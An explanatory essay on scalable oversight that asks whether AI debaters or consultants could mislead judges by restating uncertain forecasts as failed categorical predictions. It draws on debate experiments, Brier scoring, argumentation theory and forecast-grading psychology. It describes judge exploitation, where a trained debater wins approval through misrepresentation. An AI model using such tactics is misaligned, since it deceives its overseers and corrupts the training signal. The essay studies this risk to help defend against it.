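# Can judges be misled when debaters restate uncertain claims as categorical ones?

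## Debate, consultancy and the misstatement in question

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and no opponent replies. In both, the judge relies on the speakers for much of the case, including for what other people, or the other speaker, have claimed.

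Categorical restatement means reporting an uncertain claim as if it were certain. For example, someone says that an event has a 30% chance of happening, and it does not happen. A speaker then tells the judge that this person "predicted" the event and that the prediction failed. How far we can trust a verdict as a training signal depends partly on whether categorical restatement misleads judges and whether training would teach debaters to use it.

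### Why the judge is the weaker party

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people compare a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by how hard they are for people to perform or judge. People can label photographs themselves, so a model can learn that task by imitation. They can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, even though hardly anyone could steer it through one. In the hardest tasks, people can't recognise a correct answer even with an explanation, because the flaws in wrong answers are too subtle. A second system might point out a flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken and need criticising in turn. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point small enough for the judge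 to settle.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that human feedback can keep steering AI only if it stays accurate even when AI systems pass expert level. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that training will otherwise produce models that merely sound truthful.

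The judge can be a human or a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think developers would naturally use a previous-generation model to judge the next one. They imitated this by having Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge a stronger model of the same family. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's public announcement of the method, Amodei and Irving compared the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses, but conceded that humans might be poor judges.

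### One debate, one consultancy

Michael and colleagues describe their procedure in the most detail. Their judges were human, and their debaters were human or, in some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4. Each question concerned a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge was given only the question and two possible answers, one of them correct. Each debater defended one of the answers, assigned at random.

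The judge first gives each answer a probability, usually close to fifty-fifty, which both debaters can read. The debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations from the story. The software highlights quotations so that the judge knows they are verbatim. The three then take turns. The judge comments or asks questions and revises the probabilities, debater A replies, and debater B replies after reading A's reply. The judge may stop on any of these turns, and the probabilities at that moment are the verdict.

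Studies with AI debaters often simplify the debate format. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote simultaneously, with at most 150 words per argument, after which the judge read the transcript and picked an answer. Each debater also had a private scratchpad. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked for no more than 100 words per turn. There are good reasons for such limits, since attention is short and language-model judges tend to favour longer text, but a debater who corrects a misstatement has fewer words left for the argument. The order of writing also limits corrections, because neither debater can answer the other's final argument if both write the last round at once, and only the second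 speaker can if they take turns.

Consultancy removes one of the debaters. In the version that Michael and colleagues used, the consultant has read the story, the judge has not, and the consultant is randomly assigned to defend the right answer or the wrong one. The two take turns, and the judge may ask any question and stop when ready. The consultant has twice the usual allowance of text and quotation, so that the judge can receive as much per round as in a debate. This is a deliberately harsh stand-in for ordinary training from human feedback, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also examined a milder variant in 2024, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

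To train a model with either procedure, experimenters must turn the judge's verdict into a number. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model playing "Alice" wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model playing "Bob" wrote a critique. A judge model, which did not change during training, read both and voted on whether Alice won. The experimenters sampled the judge eight times and averaged the votes. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25, and the training algorithm used both rewards to adjust the model that played both roles. For human judges, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the verdicts, because people don't have time to judge every debate.

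Either way, the reward includes no separate check on whether Bob described Alice's solution correctly, so if the judge misses a misdescription, the reward won't reflect it. Judge exploitation is winning a judge's approval through the judge's systematic errors instead of through correct argument. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking".

### Why a lie should lose

The 2018 proposal rests on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which Alice and Bob can see a photograph, the judge cannot, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that the middle of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie Bob adds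 has to fit the rest of the picture, while Alice needs to find only one place where it doesn't. Eventually the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which she can reveal.

This is why, in their scheme, a debater need only refute one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Otherwise a debate would have to cover everything and would grow far too long for the judge. They also suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. If judges follow that instruction, misreporting an opponent seems likely to backfire, because the original words are a few lines earlier in the transcript and the opponent has every reason to point to them.

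The argument is weaker for uncertain claims, and Irving and colleagues identified part of the reason. A case may combine several pieces of weak evidence into something strong, but under the one-flaw rule an opponent could refute one weak piece and claim to have defeated the whole case. Their remedy was to make debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if its stated confidence is too high. They warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea needed experiments. The remedy also depends on the judge continuing to use the confidence as stated. If an opponent gets the judge to remember "30%" as "will happen", the debater will seem to have been overconfident, and the point becomes open to attack.

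In later experiments, Michael and colleagues dropped the instruction to penalise exposed lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge cannot always tell whether someone lied. Their judges mostly turned against obvious liars anyway. In some cases, though, the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, and a harsher rule would only have made the false accusation more effective. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a sequel to the original proposal, describes debate as an amplifier, which would improve on a strong judge and magnify the biases of a weak one. One question it leaves to experiment is whether debates about probabilistic questions make it "too easy to lie with statistics".

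### Claims with numbers and claims without

A categorical claim says that something is or will be so without stating any uncertainty, as in "the plant will open by June". A hedge is a word or number that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "probably" or "30%". Claims are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often such claims turn out true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about three in ten of them happen. Because calibration is a property of a set of claims, one outcome cannot establish it, and can refute it only if the stated probability was 0 or 1.

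*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a formal protocol in which debater A states a probability for each step of a computation and debater B may dispute it. The judge settles a dispute by drawing many fresh samples of that step and comparing their average with A's number. The events that people argue about in prose can seldom be sampled repeatedly like this. For example, whether a plant opens by June can be observed only once.

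To grade a forecast of a single event one needs a scoring rule. The best known comes from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced it for weather forecasts. For an event that either happens (1) or does not (0), the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance on a day when it rains scores

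(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

A categorical claim amounts to a probability of 1, so it scores 0 if right and 1, the worst possible, if wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. By the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, this means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually hold. Suppose that an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The average score is then

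*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the forecaster's expected score.

Michael and colleagues gave their judges a reason to be calibrated by scoring them with another proper rule, the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the debate. They scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave that debater's side, so debaters had a reason to be believed whether or not that side was right.

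### A plant that did not open

Suppose two debaters are arguing in July about whether a carmaker will meet its sales target for the year. Debater A argues that it will not, and cites A's own analysis from March, which gave the company's new battery plant a 30% chance of opening by June. The plant has not opened. Debater B replies, "A predicted that the plant would open by June. It is still shut. A's prediction failed, and the rest of the analysis is no better."

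B is right that the plant is closed and that A made a forecast. But A had put the odds at more than two to one against the opening, so the closed plant, if anything, supports A's side of the argument. A's forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, while the prediction B describes would have scored 1. This is a kind of straw man, a misrepresentation of an opponent's position that makes it easier to attack. B can create it just by leaving out the probability A gave, without inventing a view for A.

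In a debate, A can quote the March figure back if a round remains, but the judge must be willing to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that some model judges treated a critic's speech as testimony and did not check it. The verification tools in existing experiments would not catch B's misstatement either. The tool that Khan and colleagues gave their debaters marks a quotation as verified if it matches the source text, and B's account of what A said is not such a quotation. The instructions to debaters can also encourage the attack. The debater prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) offers points for exposing logical flaws in the opponent's arguments, and a failed prediction looks much like a flaw.

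Consultancy has no debater A, but the consultant can misstate an absent person's claim in the same way. If an engineering report gave the plant a 30% chance of opening in June, the consultant can tell the judge that the engineers promised a June opening and were wrong. The consultant can also present an analyst's "unlikely, perhaps 30%" as a failed forecast and a reason to ignore everything else she wrote. Or the consultant can misstate the case for the rejected answer by saying it depended on the plant opening on time.

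The judge can ask for the report's exact wording, but the consultant is the one who answers. Michael and colleagues observed that when a consultant argues for a wrong answer, no opponent is there to call out the misrepresentation. Careful questioning did draw out the right evidence in some of their sessions, but the judge must already suspect that something is missing, and "the engineers predicted June" gives little reason for suspicion.

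Researchers have hardly tested this exact tactic. The nearest experiment, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), included the straw man as one of seven fallacies within one of four manipulations, and did not separately test a probability restated as a failed prediction. The rest of the evidence comes from psychological research on how people grade forecasts and respond to hedged or confident speech, studies of misrepresentation in argument, and debate experiments on other kinds of deception. Applying any of this evidence to a judge who is told that A's prediction failed requires inference.

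## How a probability is turned into a failed prediction

Debater B attacks the March forecast in four steps. B drops the "30%", attributes the remaining claim ("the plant will open by June") to A, compares that claim with the fact that the plant stayed closed, and infers that A is unreliable. It is good practice to compare claims with outcomes and to trust people less when they were sure of something that didn't happen. The problem lies entirely in the first two steps, which take B only a few words.

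Stevens (2021) points out in *Fooling the Victim* that a straw man need not contain any bad reasoning. The fault appears only when someone compares the speaker's version with a more accurate account of what the other person said. A judge who checks only the logic of B's speech will therefore find little wrong with it. Aikin and Casey (2017) also conclude in *Straw man* that one can detect a misrepresentation only by knowing the correct representation, which a judge in consultancy may never see.

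Stevens notes that people can also produce straw men through carelessness or honest misunderstanding. Whatever the reason, a language model that shortens "a 30% chance of opening by June" to "forecast a June opening" drops the probability and attributes a categorical claim to the forecaster.

### Ways to lose the uncertainty

A debater can also misreport a forecast that contains no number. Suppose A wrote that the plant "could" open by June, and B reports that A said it "would". A will find this harder to correct than a deleted number, because "could" has no fixed value and A has no figure to quote.

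Forecasters often give a spread of dates instead of a single probability. A might have put the chance of an opening at 5% for April, 10% for May, 15% for June, 14% for July and 12% for August, with the rest spread thinly over later months. June is the most likely month (the mode), but 70% of the probability lies after June, and the median, the point by which A thinks an opening is as likely as not, falls in August. B can say that A "named June", which is nearly true, and let the judge treat the most likely month as a firm prediction.

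B can also drop a condition. Suppose A thought that the plant had a 90% chance of opening by June if the local authority granted a permit by January, and a 10% chance otherwise. A gave the permit a 25% chance. The overall probability of a June opening was then

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

A's 90% estimate of a June opening applied only if the permit came, and it did not. If B now says that A was "90% sure" of a June opening, a tool that checks quotations against their source would pass the quotation, because A did write that number.

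Finally, B can pick one miss from many forecasts. Suppose A is perfectly calibrated and made twenty independent forecasts, each at 90%. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so an opponent who looks for a miss will usually find one. B can report that forecast accurately, including the 90%, and still mislead the judge by leaving out the other nineteen. If B also leaves out the 90%, the miss looks worse.

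### Straw man, weak man and hollow man

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed, treats fallacies as breaches of the rules for settling a disagreement on its merits. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) lists ten such rules. Under the third, the Standpoint Rule, people may attack only a standpoint that the other party has put forward. Otherwise the two sides are discussing different claims and can't resolve the original disagreement.

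Read literally, the rule doesn't quite cover the plant example. A's standpoint is that the carmaker will miss its sales target, but B misstates only a forecast that supports it. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, explains that other scholars extend the rule to arguments, since pragma-dialectics can treat an argument as a standpoint supported by further arguments. B clearly breaks the extended rule. Younis also cites the philosopher Trudy Govier's advice that interpreters must not miss "qualifying phrases", and "a 30% chance" is one.

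A critic who picks one miss from A's twenty forecasts doesn't break the Standpoint Rule, because A did make that forecast. The critic is using a weak man, one of three forms of the straw man that Aikin and Casey distinguish in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). A weak man attacks the weakest of an opponent's real arguments and draws conclusions about the rest. In their example, a critic refutes the claim that local food saves fuel, then dismisses the whole case for eating locally, which also rested on farming methods and local economies. Turning "30%" into "will" is another form, the representational straw man, which distorts an opponent's argument and then refutes the distortion. In their example, one philosopher suggests amending a system of job interviews and another objects to "completely abandoning" it.

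A hollow man is a silly view that a speaker invents and attributes to someone vague, often with the words "some say". "Analysts promised a June opening" is a hollow man if no analyst promised one. A consultant can use this form easily because the judge has no named person whose original words could be checked.

Aikin and Casey think these distortions are fallacious when they are used to end an argument too early and to discredit the opponent's competence. A music teacher who tells a student that she sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating, but commits no fallacy, because the aim is to make her notice her intonation. B ends the argument too early and discredits A's competence by adding that "the rest of the analysis is no better". A failed prediction is more useful to B for this purpose than a misquoted sales figure, because it gives the judge a reason to discount everything A offers rather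 than a single premise.

Most theorists assume that a straw man is meant for an audience, because they expect the person misrepresented to notice the distortion. Stevens quotes John Casey's remark that a straw man works especially well when that person "is not around to respond", as is always the case in consultancy. But she argues that the person misrepresented can be fooled too, for instance after forgetting part of the reasoning behind their position. An AI debater could be fooled in a similar way if it defends an analysis written earlier and no longer has the text in view. It might accept that the prediction failed and make excuses for it, when it should reply that the analysis gave the opening only a 30% chance.

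### What the closed plant shows about A

Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. With the plant shut, A's score of 0.09 is better than that, while B's version would score 1, which is four times worse.

A single outcome depends partly on luck, so the table also gives the scores if the plant had opened and the average score if the true chance was 30%.

| Forecast of a June opening | Plant stays shut | Plant opens | Average at a true chance of 30% |
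|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (what A said) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% (B's version) | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Even over a long record, a forecaster's average score depends partly on how hard the events were to forecast. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two doctors who forecast whether patients have a disease. The first has an average score of 0.13 (lower is better) and the second 0.23, so the first looks more skilled. But only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's. Someone who gave every patient their group's rate as the probability would have scored 0.09 on the first group and about 0.25 on the second. The first doctor did worse than this simple method and the second did slightly better. A debater who quotes an opponent's poor average without mentioning how hard the events were to forecast can therefore mislead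 the judge with accurate numbers.

B, though, wants the judge to draw a conclusion about A, so we also need to know how much one miss should change the judge's trust. Suppose the judge starts at even odds between two possibilities. Either A is informed, in which case events that A gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, or A is uninformed, in which case they happen half the time whatever number A gives. The plant then fails to open. That outcome had a 70% chance if A is informed and a 50% chance if A isn't. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two:

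0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4.

Odds of 1.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 58%, so the closed plant should make the judge trust A slightly more.

Now suppose that the judge believes B and thinks A said the plant "will" open. Informed speakers are sometimes wrong when they say "will", perhaps 5% of the time. The ratio becomes

0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1,

and trust falls to 9%. The judge has seen the same plant stay shut and has moved a long way in the wrong direction.

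If A had instead given the opening an 80% chance, the miss would count against A. An informed speaker's 80% forecasts fail 20% of the time, so the ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and trust should fall from 50% to 29%. With the restatement, it falls to 9%, as before. The restatement reverses the effect of the evidence when A said 30% and exaggerates it when A said 80%. A judge may find the exaggeration harder to notice, because A did expect the plant to open and B's complaint is partly fair.

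The errors also compound. Suppose A gave each of three independent events a 30% chance, none of them happened, and B brings up all three. The correct ratio is 1.4³, or about 2.7, which raises trust to 73%. If B restates all three forecasts as certain, the ratio is 0.1³ and trust drops to about 0.1%.

These results depend on the assumptions. If informed speakers use "will" loosely and miss such claims 20% of the time, the restated prediction lowers trust only to 29%, though trust should still have risen. The assumption about uninformed speakers matters more. Suppose the events they pick happen only 10% of the time, as might be true of ambitious construction deadlines. A miss is then what we would expect from an uninformed speaker, so even A's honest 30% should lower trust slightly, to 44%. B's restatement would lower it to 5%. The restatement then no longer reverses the evidence, but it still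 greatly overstates it. These figures are for a judge who reasons correctly from what B says, and people may grade forecasts quite differently.

### When it is fair to demand a commitment

A reasonable worry on the other side is that a judge who always protects hedged claims from criticism would reward debaters for only ever saying that things "could" happen, since such claims can never be wrong. If "could" might mean any probability from 10% to 60%, the Brier score if the event doesn't happen might be anything from 0.01 to 0.36, so it can't be used to test the claim.

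Pragma-dialectics supports both this worry and the complaint about misstatement. The Language Use Rule, the last of the ten rules that van Eemeren and Garssen list, forbids deliberate misinterpretation, but it also forbids unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording. People who advance a standpoint must also defend it if asked, and van Eemeren and Garssen count making a standpoint immune to criticism as a fallacy. B may therefore press A for a commitment.

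For example, a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined a prediction by the AI company Anthropic about the AI systems of early 2027. The writer expected the prediction to prove false, but first asked what probability Anthropic had meant. Phrases such as "we expect" suggested more than 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" suggested only a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. The writer then chose one reading and said it was an assumption.

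Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. About fourteen months later US unemployment stood at 4.2%, and Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market. That can't establish the headline's claim that Amodei was wrong, because he said only what could happen and the period he gave has years left. But if unemployment never rises, Amodei can still say that it could have, so it is fair to ask him for odds. Lichtenberg has a stronger case in applying McCrory's data to another of Amodei's claims, that AI acts as a "general labor substitute for humans". McCrory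 found that unemployment had not worsened among the workers most exposed to AI compared with others, which is some evidence against wholesale replacement so far.

A critic who presses for a commitment misstates the claim if they supply the commitment themselves and hide that they did. B could fairly tell the judge that A wrote "could" and ask A what odds that meant. B could add that A was wrong if it meant better than even odds, and that the forecast was hardly worth making if it meant 5%. The judge would then still have A's own word, know that B had suggested the odds, and be able to hear A's answer, none of which is true if B says that A "predicted" the opening.

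If A gave a number, B has no reason to press for a further commitment, because "30%" is already a claim that a judge can score and add to a record. B can still argue that the number was badly calibrated, by comparing it with A's other forecasts, or that it was uninformative, by showing that anyone could have said the same. A forecaster who retreats to 50% whenever a question is hard is still penalized, with a Brier score of 0.25 each time. Yates found that people tended to retreat to 50% when they felt they knew little about an event, even though how much they thought they knew had little to do with their accuracy.

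How generously a critic must read a vague claim may depend on the setting. Stevens cites Marcin Lewiński, an argumentation theorist, who argues that the same interpretation can be a straw man where speakers owe each other charity and acceptable where they don't. Debaters assigned to opposite sides perhaps owe each other little charity, which might excuse a harsh reading of "could". It wouldn't excuse deleting "30%", because a critic doesn't need to be charitable to read a number as written.

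Speakers can also cheat in the other direction, by softening a categorical claim after it has failed. Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for replacing a claim with a more defensible one. In one of their examples, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer rightly disagreed. A blogger then defended Cantor with a different claim, that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. A debater who did say "will" could likewise claim later to have meant "probably" and accuse the opponent of a straw man. To tell which debater is misreporting the forecast, a judge needs its original wording.

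### A forecast about 2027

A public case from 2025 and 2026 combines several of these distortions. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superintelligent. In a post titled *Introducing AI 2027*, the team asked whether they really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI progress central to the story, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 in the scenario because it was "still his modal prediction" and because changing it would have been annoying. They wrote that AI could move against humans as early as 2030 if it was misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with what its makers intended, and they also described what might follow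 if it was aligned successfully.

Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, an article for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". This presents the most likely year as certain, replaces "could" with "would" and omits the condition that the AI is misaligned. It also puts the threat to humanity about three years earlier than the original forecast.

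When the article appeared in January 2026, April 2027 was still more than a year away, so there was no outcome to compare with the prediction. Sheridan instead compared it with a newer forecast, which she reported as superintelligence in 2034, and wrote that the team were going back on their predictions. Good forecasters change their probabilities as evidence comes in, but a reader who takes the first forecast for a promise will see any revision as a failure to keep it.

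Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team wrote that they had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive in 2027. They also objected that several other outlets had compared the old mode with later median estimates, although a mode and a median can differ by years even if nobody has changed their mind. They reported that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026, so he had pushed his forecast back by two or three years. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, correctly reports a delay and keeps the word "possible", but the article still measures the delay from what he "initially predicted".

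The team accepted that the comparison was "tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. A critic could fairly add that naming a scenario after one year encourages readers to treat that year as the forecast. Even a judge who has the original post could make the mistake, because the post contains the words "modal prediction" and the year 2027. The judge would need to know what a mode is to see how little that commits Kokotajlo to.

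## How people grade a forecast once the outcome is known

In the earlier calculations, trust in A fell from 50% to 9% because the judge reasoned correctly from B's false report. Real judges tend to make B's work easier by calling a forecast wrong just because the outcome the forecaster thought less likely happened. Gardner, in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, calls this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy", a term from *Superforecasting*, the book he wrote with the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

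After the 2016 US presidential election, many people said that the forecasters who had given Donald Trump a 10% or 20% chance were wrong. Gardner replied that one result can't establish this, although it gives more reason to doubt a forecast of 10% than one of 20%. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, had told Gardner and his co-author that when he gave policymakers an 80% chance of something, he "almost had to pound the table" before they saw that it might not happen. Gardner also recalled that commentators before the election would cite Hillary Clinton's odds, mostly between 70% and 95%, and then talk as if she had already won. If he is right, they were restating an uncertain claim as a categorical one even though they had no opponent to defeat and didn't mean to mislead anyone. This is his impression, however, and he did not count cases.

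Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says people sometimes treat likelihood as having only three levels: yes, no and maybe. His example is a meeting at which advisers gave President Obama estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a certain compound in Pakistan. The estimates ran from 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%, and Obama called it a coin flip. Tetlock suspects Obama would have said the odds were three to one if friends had given him the same numbers for a basketball team. People who can reason in degrees may still not do so when the subject seems too serious or unusual for odds.

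Judging a forecast by which side of 50% it fell on harms some forecasts more than others. If A gave the plant an 80% chance of opening by June and it stayed shut, many judges would call the forecast wrong even if B reported it accurately. If A had said 30%, even these judges should give A credit, because the forecast was below 50%. To make that forecast look wrong, B would have to restate it as above 50%, and could then rely on the judge to treat it as wrong.

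### Inside or outside the range

Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, studied how people grade forecasts that give a range. In their second experiment, 248 people in the United States read about two geologists who predicted how far a flood would spread from a river. One geologist gave a 50% probability that it would spread 4–7 km, and the other gave a 90% probability that it would spread 2–9 km. The two forecasts are compatible, since a single bell curve centred on 5.5 km would produce both ranges almost exactly. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside the narrow range but within the wide one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right), they rated the wide forecast 6.06 on average and the narrow one 3.17.

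Yet a 50% range should miss half the time. Participants had noticed the percentages, since 87% said the geologist with the wide range was more certain, whereas 88% had chosen the geologist with the narrow range in the first experiment, which gave no percentages. So people used the probabilities to judge how confident each geologist was, but seem to have ignored them when grading the forecasts. A judge in a debate might likewise remember that A said 30% and still grade the forecast only by whether the plant opened.

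Teigen and colleagues call this the boundary effect, and it was hard to remove. In their third experiment, 170 Norwegian students graded forecasts that each gave a range and a most likely value. The narrow forecast's most likely value was closer to the real outcome, but students still rated the wide forecast as more correct. Telling them how confident the forecaster was made no difference. Students who did better on a test of numerical skill rated the two forecasts even further apart.

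The fourth experiment is closer to what B is trying to do, because its 180 students also rated how expert the forecasters were and how much they would trust them in future. One hydrologist predicted that a lake would most likely rise by 20–60 cm. Students rated him about equally well after a rise of 40, 50 or 60 cm, but clearly lower after 70 cm. They judged the forecaster by a single forecast, as B wants the judge to do by adding that "the rest of the analysis is no better".

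It is harder to say how far these people were mistaken because, as Teigen and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed standard for how correct a forecast was after a single outcome. Someone who gives the narrow forecast a low grade may mean only that the water went outside the stated range, which is true. Participants in the second experiment were also never told that the flood had stopped between 4 and 7 km, so we can't tell how much the miss itself lowered the grade. Still, one geologist could have made both forecasts without contradiction, and it would be odd to call that geologist both mostly right and mostly wrong about the same flood.

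Changing the wording weakened the effect. In the fifth experiment, 195 students read that experts expected the lake to rise by 20–60 cm. They usually filled in 40 cm as the rise that one expert would call "most likely" and 60 cm as the rise that another would say "can" happen. After learning that the lake had risen by 70 cm, they still rated the "can" forecast as fairly accurate, even though 70 cm was outside the range. A debater who changes an opponent's "could" to "would" may therefore make people less forgiving of the forecast.

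Students were less lenient when the lake rose by only 40 cm, and rated the "can" forecast as less accurate than the "most likely" one. The closed plant is more like this case, because something A said could happen did not. Vague forecasts also don't always deserve leniency. Tetlock reports that people take "could" and "might" to mean anything from about a 10% to an 85% chance, and he thinks pundits use such words partly because nobody can then score their forecasts.

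### Who picked the winner

People also prefer forecasts that get the main result right, even when another forecast is numerically closer. Naborn (2024) describes an experiment, run with Jonathan Bogard, in which 164 people compared two predictions about an election. One pundit said Smith would win by 9 points, and the other said Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3, so the first pundit was off by 6 points and the second by 4. Participants preferred the first pundit, who had named the winner.

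It makes some sense to prefer a forecaster who picked the winner of an election, since most people care more about who will govern than about the margin. In a second experiment, with 443 people, Naborn and Bogard varied how much the winner mattered by having two fans predict either the final score of a match or the score at half-time. The preference for the fan who had picked the leading team was weaker when the predictions were for half-time. But having picked a winner may be a poor reason to trust someone's next prediction. In a simulated tournament based on professional forecasts of American football, forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those whose predicted scores had been closer.

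This suggests that B can also gain by making the June date seem to be the result that matters. A's analysis might have been mainly about how many cars the company would sell, with the plant as one uncertain part. If B turns the discussion to whether A "got June right", the judge may grade the analysis on that.

In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) found across 16 studies that people care more about the difference between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one than about the same difference between two worse predictions. One explanation he suggested is that people remember past predictions coarsely, perhaps only as right or wrong. He tested predictions of single values, such as tomorrow's temperature, not probabilities. If people treat probabilities the same way, restating 80% as "will" would do only a little extra harm, because the judge would already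 have counted the 80% forecast as a miss.

### Words, numbers and lost credibility

A forecaster's choice between words and numbers also affects how people judge the forecaster once they know the outcome. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, had 291 people read about a volcano whose lava had a low chance of travelling 3.5 km. The volcanologist called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions in one order or the other. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had travelled beyond 3.5 km. Credibility fell in every group, least for "20% likelihood" and most for "unlikely". When the number followed "unlikely" in brackets, ratings were still lower than for the number alone.

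Some loss of trust is reasonable when an event given a 20% chance happens, or when one given an 80% chance doesn't. But people lost more trust when the forecast said "unlikely" than when it gave a number. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the event seems to contradict the forecast when it does happen.

Other researchers later tested this explanation in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined that a financial adviser had told them how likely a stock was to rise substantially. The adviser said "unlikely", "likely", "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" (25% and 75% in the second experiment). Participants then learned that they had followed the forecast, buying the stock if the chance was high and staying out if it was low, and had ended up richer or poorer. They rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit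 or blame the adviser deserved and their future trust in the adviser, and the researchers combined these ratings into one credibility score. A forecast counted as accurate if the more likely outcome happened. Advisers averaged 6.97 after accurate forecasts and 3.92 after inaccurate ones in the first experiment, and 5.50 and 2.61 in the second.

This gap does not prove that people grade forecasts as right or wrong. In the second experiment, every numerical forecast was off by either 25 or 75 percentage points, so someone who graded forecasts by how far off they were would have favoured the same advisers. The credibility score also included blame for an imaginary financial loss, which people may assign without thinking about probability.

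When the stock rose after a low forecast, advisers who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely", which agrees with the volcano study. When the stock fell, as the low forecast had suggested it would, advisers who had said "unlikely" had more credibility. For high forecasts, using a word or a number made no difference to credibility, whether or not the stock rose. Jenkins, Harris and Lark had already found in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* that a number helped after a surprising outcome only if the forecast probability was low.

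The researchers' explanation is that "unlikely" is clear advice against buying, while "a 20% chance" of a large gain might sound like a reason to buy. Participants in the larger experiment did find the word a clearer recommendation than the low number, although they found numbers clearer about probability.

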